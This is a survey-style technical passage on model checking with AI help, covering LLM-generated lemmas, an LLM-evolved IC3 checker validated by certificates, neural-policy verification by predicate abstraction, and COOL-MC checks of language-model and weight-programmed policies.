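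These systems can tolerate many wrong guesses. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025) counted them on 109 tasks. Their best setup, with Claude Opus 4.7, solved 94 tasks, although only 2,093 of its 6,251 candidate lemmas were inductive on their own. The checker could not process 208 of the candidates, and about 1,000 others did not pass a check of the first 30 steps.

Peled and colleagues solved 27 of 31 harder tasks by taking the best result from all their models and settings. The commercial checker JasperGold solved 25 by itself, and rIC3 solved 13. But rIC3 took 0.06 seconds on one memory design that took the language models six minutes, so it makes sense to try a conventional engine first.

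### Rewriting the checker itself

A language model can also improve IC3's code before the checker is put to use. *IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from IC3ref, a simple textbook implementation, and used GPT-5-Codex to propose small code changes over 200 rounds. Each patch could add at most 80 lines, and only in chosen parts of the algorithm, such as generalization or pushing. One accepted change makes the checker skip frames where pushing lemmas has repeatedly failed. The finished checker runs without a language model.

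Here a bad guess by the language model could make the verdict wrong, because the language model edits the program that produces the verdict. Miao and colleagues therefore required a certificate for every answer on their 100 development problems. One patch would have been accepted on the number of problems solved alone, which it raised by nine, but the system rejected it because its answers failed validation.

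The evolved checker also did well on problems it had not seen during development, with 30 minutes for each:

| Checker | Unseen competition problems (100) | Industrial problems (302) |
|---|---|---|
| IC3ref | 75 | 187 |
| IC3ref with the CaDiCaL SAT solver | 85 | 198 |
| ABC | 88 | 185 |
| rIC3 with CaDiCaL | 89 | 182 |
| Evolved checker, also with CaDiCaL | 94 | 225 |

Replacing the SAT solver alone accounts for 10 of the 19 extra competition problems solved, but only 11 of the 38 extra industrial ones, so the industrial result is the stronger evidence for the evolved heuristics. The comparison with rIC3 is less direct because CaDiCaL replaced rIC3's own solver.

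Validation during development can't rule out bugs that appear only on other designs, so users of the evolved checker should keep validating its certificates.

### Predicting the verdict without a proof

*Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* (Krsmanovic, Ghanem et al., 2025) trains networks to predict directly whether a circuit satisfies an LTL formula. One network takes the circuit as AIGER text, and the other takes the formula. Both start as copies of CodeBERT, a language model for code, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Training moves the embeddings of a circuit and a formula closer together if the circuit satisfies the formula, and further apart otherwise.

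The training data consists of 295,665 matching pairs of formulas and circuits. Krsmanovic and colleagues generated the formulas and used a synthesis tool, Strix, to build a circuit that satisfies each one. Mismatches come from pairing each circuit in a batch of 128 with the other 127 formulas, which gives 16,256 combinations that are treated as mismatches in training. About 4% of these labels are wrong, because a circuit can happen to satisfy another circuit's formula.

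The main test was retrieval. The system received a formula and ranked a collection of circuits, only one of which satisfied it. In a second version, the system received a circuit and looked for another that could replace it.

| Query | Circuits to choose from | Match in top 1% | Match in top 10% | Average rank | Best baseline's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 100 | 27% | 58% | 17 | 41 |
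| Formula | 1,000 | 40% | 85% | 99 | 482 |
| Circuit | 100 | 17% | 50% | 19 | 43 |
| Circuit | 1,000 | 40% | 80% | 117 | 427 |

The baselines are close to random guessing, which would give average ranks of about 50 and 500. The contrastive model is clearly better, although the tests with 1,000 circuits used only 20 queries each.

Krsmanovic and colleagues also trained a classifier to answer the model-checking question with yes or no. Starting from the contrastive networks raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, from 0.839 to 0.894 (a perfect score is 1). Even with a much higher score, its answers would not be proofs, because the classifier outputs neither an invariant nor a violating run for a solver to check. Changing a single gate can also reverse the correct answer while leaving the circuit's text almost the same.

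Retrieval can still save work if a model checker verifies the results. An engineer could check only the ten highest-ranked circuits out of 1,000. In the formula test, the right circuit was among the top ten in 8 of 20 searches.

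## Checking neural policies by grouping states

When a neural network picks the actions, a bounded check needs a copy of the network for every decision in a run. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), introduced policy predicate abstraction, which needs only one copy per solver call. The method groups states and uses a solver to find which groups the policy can move between. If no chain of moves leads from a starting group to a group with an unsafe state, the policy is safe on runs of any length.

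A small example has one integer x between 0 and 10, which starts at 0. The value 10 is unsafe. The policy can "increase" x by 1 or "stay". Its network scores "increase" as ReLU(5 − x), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with 0, and scores "stay" as 0.5. The policy takes the action with the higher score. At x = 4 the scores are 1 and 0.5, so x increases. At x = 5 they are 0 and 0.5, so x stays at 5 forever.

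### JANI, the input format

The tools for this method, written at Saarland University, read the environment from a JANI file. Budde, Dehnert and colleagues proposed the format in *JANI* (2017) as a common language for probabilistic model checkers, the role that MoXI has for checkers without probabilities. A JANI model is a network of automata that run in parallel. Each automaton has locations, variables and edges. Slightly simplified, the edge for "increase" looks like this:

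```
{ "location": "run",
  "action": "increase",
  "guard": { "op": "<", "left": "x", "right": 10 },
  "destinations": [
    { "location": "run",
      "assignments": [
        { "ref": "x",
          "value": { "op": "+", "left": "x", "right": 1 } } ] } ] }
```

The guard is the condition under which the edge is available. JANI stores expressions such as "x + 1" as small trees rather than text, so a tool can read the file with any standard JSON library and needs no separate expression parser. Budde and colleagues kept the core definition to five printed pages. They expected programs to write most JANI files by translating models from languages that are easier for people to use.

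An edge can have several destinations, each with a probability. The model is a Markov chain if every state has at most one available edge, and a Markov decision process if some states offer a choice of edges. JANI also covers transition systems without probabilities, and systems with clocks or continuous motion. A list of synchronisation vectors specifies which automata have to take an edge together, so that, for example, a controller and its environment can both move on "increase".

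Storm and the Modest Toolset, two probabilistic model checkers, read JANI directly, and PRISM can use it through a converter. *The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set* provides all its models in JANI. AS2FM's *SCXML to JANI Conversion* describes a translator from SCXML, a common state-machine format, so robot software can also be converted to JANI.

The Saarland tools take the network as a separate input and match each of its outputs to an action label in the JANI file. Several edges can share a label, so the same action can have different effects in different states, or more than one possible result in the same state. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for instance, the network only has to choose between left, right, up and down, and the edges determine which tile moves.

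### Which steps between groups are possible

A predicate is a condition on the variables, such as x ≤ 5. Two states belong to the same group if every predicate is either true in both or false in both, so k predicates give at most 2ᵏ groups. The single predicate x ≤ 5 splits the states into a low group, 0 to 5, and a high group, 6 to 10.

Ordinary predicate abstraction, which dates from 1997, allows a step from one group to another if some state in the first has an edge to some state in the second. In the example, it allows a step from low to high, because 5 can increase to 6. The high group contains 10, so the proof fails. Policy predicate abstraction adds the condition that the policy picks that action in that same state. The solver then has to find numbers that satisfy all of these:

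- x is in the low group: 0 ≤ x ≤ 5
- the action increases x: x′ = x + 1
- the new value is in the high group: x′ > 5
- the hidden neuron has the value h = (5 − x if 5 − x > 0, otherwise 0)
- the policy picks "increase": h > 0.5

The first three leave only x = 5, where h is 0, so there is no solution. "Stay" doesn't change x, so no step leaves the low group. The policy is safe, and x ≤ 5 is an inductive invariant of the closed loop. Any threshold from 5 to 9 would also work. The proof would fail with x ≤ 4, because the policy still increases x at 4.

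Larger networks work the same way. The state variables are the inputs, each neuron contributes a weighted sum followed by an if-then-else, and the chosen action's output must exceed every other output. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has 128 if-then-else choices, so it has up to 2¹²⁸ on/off combinations. When Vinzent and colleagues used the general SMT solver Z3 for every step, they could build the groups in only a few of their test cases.

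### Cheaper tests before the full one

Most pairs of groups have no step between them, and a weaker test can often show this. If the conditions for a step have no solution without the network, adding the network won't create one. If the policy never picks "increase" anywhere in a group, the tool can skip every "increase" step from that group. This second test still includes the network, and it sometimes took more time than it saved.

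The most useful weaker test treats the integers as real numbers. This makes it possible to use Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks. If Marabou finds no solution among the real numbers, there is none among the integers. If it does find one, the solution may be fractional. In the example, x = 4.2 satisfies every condition, since h is 0.8 and x′ is 5.2. (Writing the third condition as x′ ≥ 6, which means the same for integers, would avoid this case.)

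The tool then splits the problem into x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 5 and calls Marabou again on each half. In the first half, x′ is at most 5, and in the second, h is 0, so neither has a solution. The tool therefore has an exact answer for the integers without using Z3 on the network. This search, called branch and bound, was only slightly slower than accepting every fractional solution as a possible step. Accepting them all is also sound but can make a safe policy look unsafe.

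Vinzent and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, trained by reinforcement learning on four planning problems:

- In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall.
- In Blocksworld, the policy restacks six or eight blocks and must not leave too many on the table.
- In the 8-puzzle, some tile positions are unsafe.
- In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load.

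The predicates were chosen by hand. For Blocksworld, the method proved the policies safe once the predicates captured everything except move costs. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 starting groups safe. On Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates separated every state, and listing the states directly took less than a second.

Listing the states used up the available 4 GB of memory on the other three problems. Bounded model checking found a few short unsafe runs on those problems, but did not get past seven steps in 12 hours.

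The method's speed depended heavily on the number of predicates. With too few, each group is large and the solver calls are hard, while too many predicates produce too many groups. With an intermediate number, the method was sometimes faster than ordinary predicate abstraction without a policy because a fixed policy reaches fewer groups, even though the method's formulas are larger.

### Choosing the predicates automatically

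We can't expect users to guess the right predicates. In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The tool starts with no predicates and searches for a chain of groups that leads to an unsafe state. If real states can follow the chain under the policy, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise the chain is spurious, and the tool adds predicates to rule it out.

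In the example, all values of x start in one group, which contains both the starting state, 0, and the unsafe state, 10. The chain is spurious because the starting state is safe, so the tool separates 10 from the rest. The only way to reach 10 is from 9, and the policy stays at 9, so the proof is complete after one refinement. It uses the predicate x ≤ 9, whereas a person might choose x ≤ 5.

A chain can also be spurious because of the policy alone. Suppose there is a third action, "jump", which sets x to 10 from any state, and the policy picks it only at 8 and 9. With the groups "0 to 9" and "10", the solver finds a step from the first to the second, for example from x = 8. The real run starts at 0, where a jump would also reach 10, but the policy doesn't pick it there.

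The 2023 tool can fix this in two ways. One is witness splitting, which separates the state the run reached (0) from the state where the policy picks the action (8), here with the predicate x < 8. The policy never jumps from 7 or below, and at 7 it stays, so this one predicate finishes the proof. If the solver had returned 9 instead of 8, the proof would have taken two rounds.

Concretization exclusion isolates only the state that the run reached, so it would take six rounds to isolate states 0 through 5 in turn. In the experiments, it was faster on some easy problems, but witness splitting solved three more.

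To check a chain, the tool takes one run that the environment allows and evaluates the network on each of its states. This can miss an unsafe run along the same chain, but an exact check would need a formula with a copy of the network for every step. Vinzent and colleagues showed that checking one run is enough for the tool to eventually prove the policy safe or find an unsafe run, because each refinement splits at least one group and there are finitely many states. In practice, the tool can run out of time first.

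The tool first explores the groups that agree with the unsafe condition on the most predicates. Without this search order, it solved seven fewer problems.

With witness splitting, the tool settled 20 of 27 policies within 12 hours each, proving 14 safe and 6 unsafe. The quickest safety proof took nine seconds, for a 16-neuron policy with four blocks. The slowest took almost 12 hours and 128 predicates, for a 64-neuron policy in the 8-puzzle. nuXmv, given the network as ordinary constraints, proved none of the policies safe. It found an unsafe run for each of the six unsafe policies, and was faster than the tool on three of them. Those runs were at most four steps long.

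### Policies that are safe because they stall

A network can pick an action that isn't available, such as moving a tile off the board. In the 2022 and 2023 versions, the run then stops. A policy that gets stuck never reaches an unsafe state, so the method can prove it safe.

Developers often add a filter so that the policy takes the highest-scoring action among those available. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) added this filter in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*. Without the filter, the policy chooses "increase" if it scores higher than each other action. The filter changes each of those conditions to "increase scores higher than the other action, or the other action is unavailable". An action is unavailable if every one of its edges fails at least one part of that edge's guard, so the solver's formula has many more either-or choices.

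A direct encoding lists every combination of failed guard parts. For an action with five edges and four parts per guard, that is 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead wrote one short condition per edge and dropped any condition that the group's bounds already settle. On one policy with four blocks, all their improvements together cut the time from over 11 hours to 40 seconds.

They also changed the requirement, so that a run ends when it reaches the goal and anything after that doesn't count. This change did not affect any verdict, but the filter did:

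| Problem | Policies | 2023, no filter: safe / unsafe / unsolved | 2024, with filter: safe / unsafe / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 1 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 3 |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 / 1 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 5 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 6 / 0 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| Total | 27 | 14 / 6 / 7 | 8 / 10 / 9 |

Both 8-puzzle policies that were proved safe in 2023 are unsafe with the filter. The 2023 proofs were correct but relied on the policies getting stuck. The filter caused no such reversal in Blocksworld, where it mostly made the proofs slower.

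Jain, Cascioli and colleagues also found in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) that the 8-puzzle and original Transport policies never reached the goal, so the Blocksworld proofs are the best evidence that the method works on useful policies.

### Replacing the network with decision trees

The method works for any kind of policy, as long as a solver can handle the steps between groups. Jain and colleagues used it on tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. In the example, one split is enough to make the same choices as the ReLU network on every integer. "Increase" scores 1 if x < 5 and 0 otherwise, and "stay" always scores 0.5.

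Trees are easier to analyse because each leaf covers a box (a range for each variable) in which the score is constant. Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles, searches for a box in which the policy selects a given action. It accepts only conditions on single variables, such as 2 ≤ x < 5, but describing a step also requires conditions that relate variables, such as x′ = x + 1.

Jain and colleagues turn those conditions into extra trees. For each pair of values that breaks x′ = x + 1, they add a tree that lowers the score of the action under test. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of 1 is enough, because the action then scores at most 0 and can't score higher than any other. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but these conditions usually involve only a few.

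The tree policies were trained to imitate neural ones and had 5 to 30 trees of depth 4 to 15. Besides Blocksworld and Transport, the tests included Beluga, which is based on a logistics problem at Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive in a different order from the one a factory needs, and the racks that hold them in between must never all be full. Most of the tree policies reached the goal about as often as the neural policies they imitated, though good ones were sometimes hard to train for Beluga.

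Verification was faster for the trees in all but one case, often by orders of magnitude. Several tree policies took seconds to verify, while verification of the neural teacher timed out after 12 hours. nuXmv also performed much better on trees than on networks, and with the action filter it beat the new method on Beluga and on a revised version of Transport. Trees are worth trying first for anyone who needs a proof and can choose the type of policy.

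A proof about the trees doesn't apply to the network they imitate. In one experiment, a Turtlebot robot had to avoid driving into a wall, and the neural teacher was unsafe. The tree policies trained to imitate it were safe because they happened to turn when the robot was one step from the wall. This experiment was the method's first use on real-valued variables, which allow infinitely many states. For a safe neural policy, the proof took about the same time however many steps from the wall the robot started.

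### Bounding the probability of failure

All these versions treat chance as a worst case, so a policy counts as unsafe if any sequence of random outcomes could lead to an unsafe state. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) instead bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The bound assumes the worst starting state and, if the JANI model leaves choices open after the policy has picked an action, the worst of those choices.

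Suppose that "increase" in the original example adds 1 with probability 0.9 and wrongly sets x to 10 with probability 0.1. In JANI, its edge gets a second destination. The policy takes five increases to get from 0 to 5, so it fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

The grouped model allows everything that the real system can do, and possibly more, so its highest failure probability is an upper bound on the true one. With the groups "0 to 5", "6 to 9" and "10", this bound is 1, because an increase usually stays within the first group and the grouped model can repeat it forever, with a 0.1 risk each time. The bound falls to 0.41 only when each value from 0 to 5 has its own group. One predicate was enough to prove the original example safe, but a useful bound on the probability needs several more.

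To get a lower bound on the probability of failure, the tool collects individual unsafe paths and adds up their probabilities. The policy fails on the first increase with probability 0.1, on the second with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and on the third with probability 0.081. These three paths alone give a lower bound of 0.271.

The paths in such a sum must all begin in the same state. If x could start at 0 or 4, a group containing both might combine a path possible only from 0 with one possible only from 4, and adding their probabilities would overstate the risk. The tool therefore looks for a single starting state from which the policy can follow all the paths. If it finds none, it adds predicates that split the starting states. This check can miss a real failure, but the refinement then continues and still ends with a correct answer.

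The tool narrows the two bounds until they are at most 0.05 apart, or until it runs out of time or memory. If it stops early, the bounds reached so far are still valid. On 32 test cases, again with hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons, it finished 16 within 12 hours. In ten of those, the result was only that the policy fails with probability at least 0.95. The other six, all without the action filter, have informative upper bounds:

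| Problem | Policy considers move costs | Neurons per hidden layer | Failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | No | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | No | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 4 blocks | No | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 4 blocks | Yes | 16 | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 seconds |
| 4 blocks | Yes | 32 | 0.27 to 0.28 | 19 minutes |
| 6 blocks | No | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4 hours |

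These failure rates are high because Vinzent and colleagues changed the problems so that random events can lead to failure. In Blocksworld, for example, blocks can drop onto the table. The experiments show that the method can measure a large risk, but they don't yet show that it can certify that a risk is very small.

Ten of the 16 unfinished cases, including all four Transport cases, got no further than a range from 0.1 to 1. Others had too many paths. The tool had to collect more than 10,000 paths in eight cases, most of which used the action filter, which tends to create many unlikely paths.

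### Why existing probabilistic checkers did poorly

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five existing checkers: Storm, PRISM, ePMC, PET and the Modest Toolset. None of them accepts a neural network as input, so the researchers encoded the network as an extra automaton. It computes the neurons' values in internal steps and then synchronises with the environment on the chosen action.

ePMC and the Modest Toolset can store those values as real numbers. The other three can't, so their versions used rounded integers. The rounded network may choose differently from the original, which means that even a successful run would not have been a proof about the original policy.

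Almost every run exceeded 12 hours or 4 GB of memory. Encoding the network adds variables and steps for its neurons, and most of the engines then compute the network's arithmetic separately for each state they reach. Policy predicate abstraction can rule out a step for a whole group of states with one call to a solver designed for neural networks. Storm's abstraction engine also groups states by predicates but failed on every case, so grouping alone wasn't enough.

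Storm solved only one case, a 16-neuron policy with six blocks. Its explicit engine, which builds the reachable states one at a time, took 180 seconds, while the new method took less than 80.

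## Checking policies, including language models, one reachable state at a time

In the last comparison, the probabilistic checkers had to explore the network along with its environment. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool of the same name that keeps the network out of the model. The tool runs the policy as an ordinary program alongside the checker Storm. Each time it reaches a new state while building the model, it queries the policy for an action and adds only the states that this action can lead to. Storm then computes probabilities on the finished Markov chain.

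### Building the chain

The user describes the environment in PRISM, a modeling language that shares its name with the checker it was written for. In this small example, a robot has to carry a glass to a table:

```
mdp
module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 carrying, 1 delivered, 2 broken, 3 waiting

  [walk] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=0);
  [call] s=0 -> 1:(s'=3);
  [wait] s=3 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=3);
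  [end]  s=1 -> 1:(s'=1);
  [end]  s=2 -> 1:(s'=2);
endmodule

label "goal" = s=1;
```

Each command has an action in square brackets, a guard, and the possible results with their probabilities. In state 0, the robot can walk, which delivers the glass with probability 0.8, breaks it with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. It can instead call a person and wait.

Suppose the policy under test chooses to walk in state 0. COOL-MC starts in that state, queries the policy, and adds states 1 and 2 and a loop from state 0 to itself. Both new states lead only to themselves, so the chain is finished. It has three states because the policy's actions never lead to state 3.

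Let x be the probability of reaching the goal from state 0. The robot either gets there on this step or stays put and faces the same situation again:

x = 0.8 + 0.1x, so x = 0.8 / 0.9 = 8/9 ≈ 0.889

The policy therefore meets the requirement P≥0.85 [F "goal"] but violates P≥0.9 [F "goal"]. For larger chains, Storm solves many such equations together, as Volk, Heck and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026).

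Storm can also compute the best probability any policy could achieve. Here it is 1, because a robot that calls for help eventually gets the glass delivered. But that calculation requires the whole model, including state 3.

### Network size and the number of states

COOL-MC treats the network as a black box and queries it once per reachable state, so a bigger network makes each query slower but doesn't enlarge the chain. The tests of policy predicate abstraction used hidden layers of at most 64 neurons. Gross (2026), in a later paper also titled *COOL-MC*, checked a policy with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, or more than 800,000 weights.

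That policy plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years with a limited budget. COOL-MC built 27,856 reachable states and got a failure probability of 3.5% in 51 seconds. The full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, over 200 times as many transitions as the chain. It was still small enough for Storm to show that the best policy never lets a bridge fail. (Gross made up most of the deterioration rates, so the 3.5% doesn't describe real bridges.)

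Because the policy is a separate program, it is easy to change its inputs and rebuild the chain. Gross changed the inputs to always indicate the last four years of the plan. The failure probability rose to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance when its inputs indicate that the plan will end soon.

The number of reachable states is the real limit. In one of the 2022 tests, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. The laptop had 8 GB of memory:

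| Grid | States in full model | States under the policy | Transitions in full model | Transitions under the policy | Building | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 119 million | 29 million | 52 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 212 million | 52 million | 65 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 360 million | 89 million | 110 minutes | Failed |

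Storm ran out of memory on the full model even for the smallest of these grids, so building only the policy's chain made slightly larger grids checkable. But the chain still had exactly 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶ reachable states, one for every combination of positions of three objects with two coordinates each. A policy can restrict only what it controls, and here the obstacles move at random and can reach every position. In a taxi task with less randomness, the policy's chain had 252 states, compared with 8,576 in the full model.

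### Policies that choose at random

Some policies give each action a probability. COOL-MC originally replaced such a policy with one that always takes the most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) instead keeps every action with nonzero probability. If a policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, then moving up contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the chain's probability of entering that state next.

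Simplifying a policy can change the result of a check. In a game where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the collision probability was 0 for the simplified policy but 1 for the real one, because even a rare bad move eventually happens over an unlimited run.

The exact method also requires more computation. On a small obstacle task, the chain grew from 625 to 15,625 states, and the running time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes.

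### Language models as policies

Since COOL-MC only asks for actions, the policy doesn't have to be a small network. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, connected it to language models running on a local machine. They define the policy as:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The encoder I turns the state s into a prompt, the language model f answers it, and the parser O extracts an action from the answer. If the answer contains no valid action, the parser can return a default action. With fixed random seeds, the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

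They used three environments:

- In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into one of four holes. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The prompt gives the rules, the positions of the holes and the agent's current position, and asks for one direction.
- In Taxi, a car must not run out of fuel. The prompt gives its coordinates, its remaining fuel and the location of the gas station.
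- In Stock Market, a trader buys, sells or holds shares and must not lose all its money and stock. The prompt gives the prices, capital and holdings.

The table shows the probability of failure for each policy:

| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls in | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
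| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are small models from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers don't describe what the best language models of late 2026 would do. The numbers are more useful as examples of how to read a verdict.

Mistral gets a perfect score on Frozen Lake without ever reaching the frisbee, which is six moves away, because its chain has only four states. A policy can avoid falling in within four cells only by answering "up" everywhere in the top row, where the agent bumps into the edge or slides sideways forever. The trained network falls in more often because it crosses the lake, and 0.18 is about the lowest risk for a policy that reaches the frisbee as often as possible. Checking a second requirement, about reaching the goal, would have exposed the problem, as it would have for the planning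 policies that were safe because they got stuck.

The zeros for Taxi are also weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The prompt lists only the four directions and never mentions picking up or dropping off passengers, so a "safe" taxi may just drive around and refuel. The trained network's chain has 252 states, while no language model's has more than 11. In Stock Market, a trader who never buys can't go bankrupt, and the tests didn't check whether the trader made a profit.

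The language models accounted for nearly all the running time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. Llama 3.2 took about one second per state in Stock Market. At that speed, the 1.8 million states of the 11 × 11 obstacle grid would take 20 days, whereas COOL-MC with a small network took about an hour. The language model's size therefore limits how many states it is practical to query, even though it doesn't change the number of states.

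### What the verdict depends on

Storm's probability is exact for the whole combination of language model, prompt, parser and seed. Changing any of them makes a new policy, which needs a new check.

A reworded prompt could change the action in any state. The parser can also affect the results. DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers in Taxi, where its chain has only six states, so its score of 0 may be partly due to the fallback action.

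Fixing the seed is a bigger restriction, because language models normally pick each word at random from a probability distribution, and a fixed seed keeps only one answer for each prompt. The wall-climbing game showed how much such a simplified policy can differ from the real one. The exact method of 2024 needs the probability of each action, but Ollama, the software that ran the language models, didn't provide word probabilities at the time.

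The method also assumes that the policy has no memory. Each prompt describes only the current state, while a deployed agent usually sees what it did before. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent models whose states include memory and the history of tool calls. Including this history makes exact checking possible in principle, but remembering the last five moves, with four options per move, can multiply the number of states by 4⁵ = 1,024. The survey also covers ProbGuard, which avoids building this larger state space by estimating a Markov chain from recorded runs. Its warnings are statistical and don't cover every reachable state.

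### A language model that writes the network

A language model can instead write a small neural network once, and the network then makes all the decisions. The network is fast, has no memory and always gives the same answer for the same state, which suits COOL-MC well.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) attributes the term "weight-space programming" to a blog post that MIT researchers published on 2 November 2026. In weight-space programming, a language model reads or writes a network's weights as plain numbers, without training. In the MIT post, GPT-6 Astra wrote a 20,486-weight network that played a version of the game Breakout.

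In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), Gross added a model checker. The prompt reminds the language model how to build rules out of ReLU neurons. For a whole number x and a threshold c, two neurons make a step function:

step(x ≥ c) = ReLU(x − c + 1) − ReLU(x − c)

With c = 4, the step tests whether a taxi has at least 4 units of fuel:

| Fuel | ReLU(fuel − 3) | ReLU(fuel − 4) | Difference |
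|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

(This only works for whole numbers. With 3.5 units of fuel, the difference would be 0.5.)

One more neuron in the next layer can combine two such tests, g₁ and g₂, by computing ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 1), which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A large weight from this neuron to the output for "left", for example, makes the network go left whenever both conditions hold. The rule uses five hidden neurons in total.

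The language model receives the PRISM code, the requirement, a description of the environment and the shape of the network. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Writing.** The language model writes all the weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each. The tool runs the network on these states and returns any mismatches for correction.
2. **Repair from examples.** Storm computes the best actions for every state of the full model. The language model sees up to 200 states where its network chooses a worse action and edits the weights.
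3. **Repair from the checker.** COOL-MC builds the chain, and Storm computes the probability. If it is too low, the language model sees the probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states, and one simulated run. It has to work out for itself which actions are at fault.

Both kinds of repair can take up to five rounds, and the tool returns the best network that Storm has checked.

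### How well the written policies did

Gross ran two open-weight language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each per task. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which for the taxi means about 1,600 numbers to write.

| Task | States in full model | Best possible probability | Networks that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: reach the goal | 17 | 0.822 | 6 of 6 |
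| Taxi: complete two jobs | 8,560 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Stock Market: reach a capital of 50 | 14,551 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Taxi: complete three jobs, with the networks written for two | 16,496 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Taxi: complete two jobs and obey a fuel rule | 6,880 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

All 18 runs on the first three tasks were optimal before either kind of repair to the language model's networks. Some of these networks were wrong in most states. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks chose a best action in only 39% of states, but their mistakes didn't affect the two jobs.

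Such mistakes can matter when the task changes. The two taxi networks that failed at three jobs completed the third with probability 0. The original task ended after the second job, so the networks' behavior beyond that point was untested.

The fuel rule requires that the taxi never carries a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel until it has completed both jobs:

P≥1 [¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2]

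All six runs ended with a network that obeys this rule. Five of the networks obeyed it as first written, and the sixth did so after being repaired from examples.

DeepSeek's network, one of the first five, initially obeyed the rule with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 38% of states. Repair from examples raised that share to 98.4%, but the few remaining mistakes were in states that mattered for the rule, and the probability of obeying it fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the checker, the probability returned to 1.

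This is a good argument for checking the final network, because an accuracy of 98.4% looks safe. It is weaker evidence that the checker's feedback helps language models repair policies. The feedback fixed one network in 24 runs, and that network had been fine until the previous step damaged it. The rule also wasn't very strict, since four of the six taxi networks written without it already satisfied it.

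The language model was not strictly needed in these experiments, because Storm had to solve the full model to produce the examples, and that solution already gives a best action for every state. Having a language model write networks would be more useful where the full model is too large to solve but the Markov chain induced by the policy is not. The procedure allows this because repair from examples is optional, but Gross didn't test it on such a problem.

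Of the language models' 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had the wrong number of rows, such as 31 or 33 instead of 32. The tool caught these errors before Storm ran, so their only effect was extra calls. DeepSeek needed about 12 calls per run for the fuel rule and Kimi about three.

### Compiling a plan into weights

The tasks suited the method because a few rules are enough to solve them. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that language models first devise a program and then translate it into weights. The researchers had two language models turn Astra's Breakout network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

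Where no short program exists, the results are much worse. Astra's networks for recognizing handwritten digits were right 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

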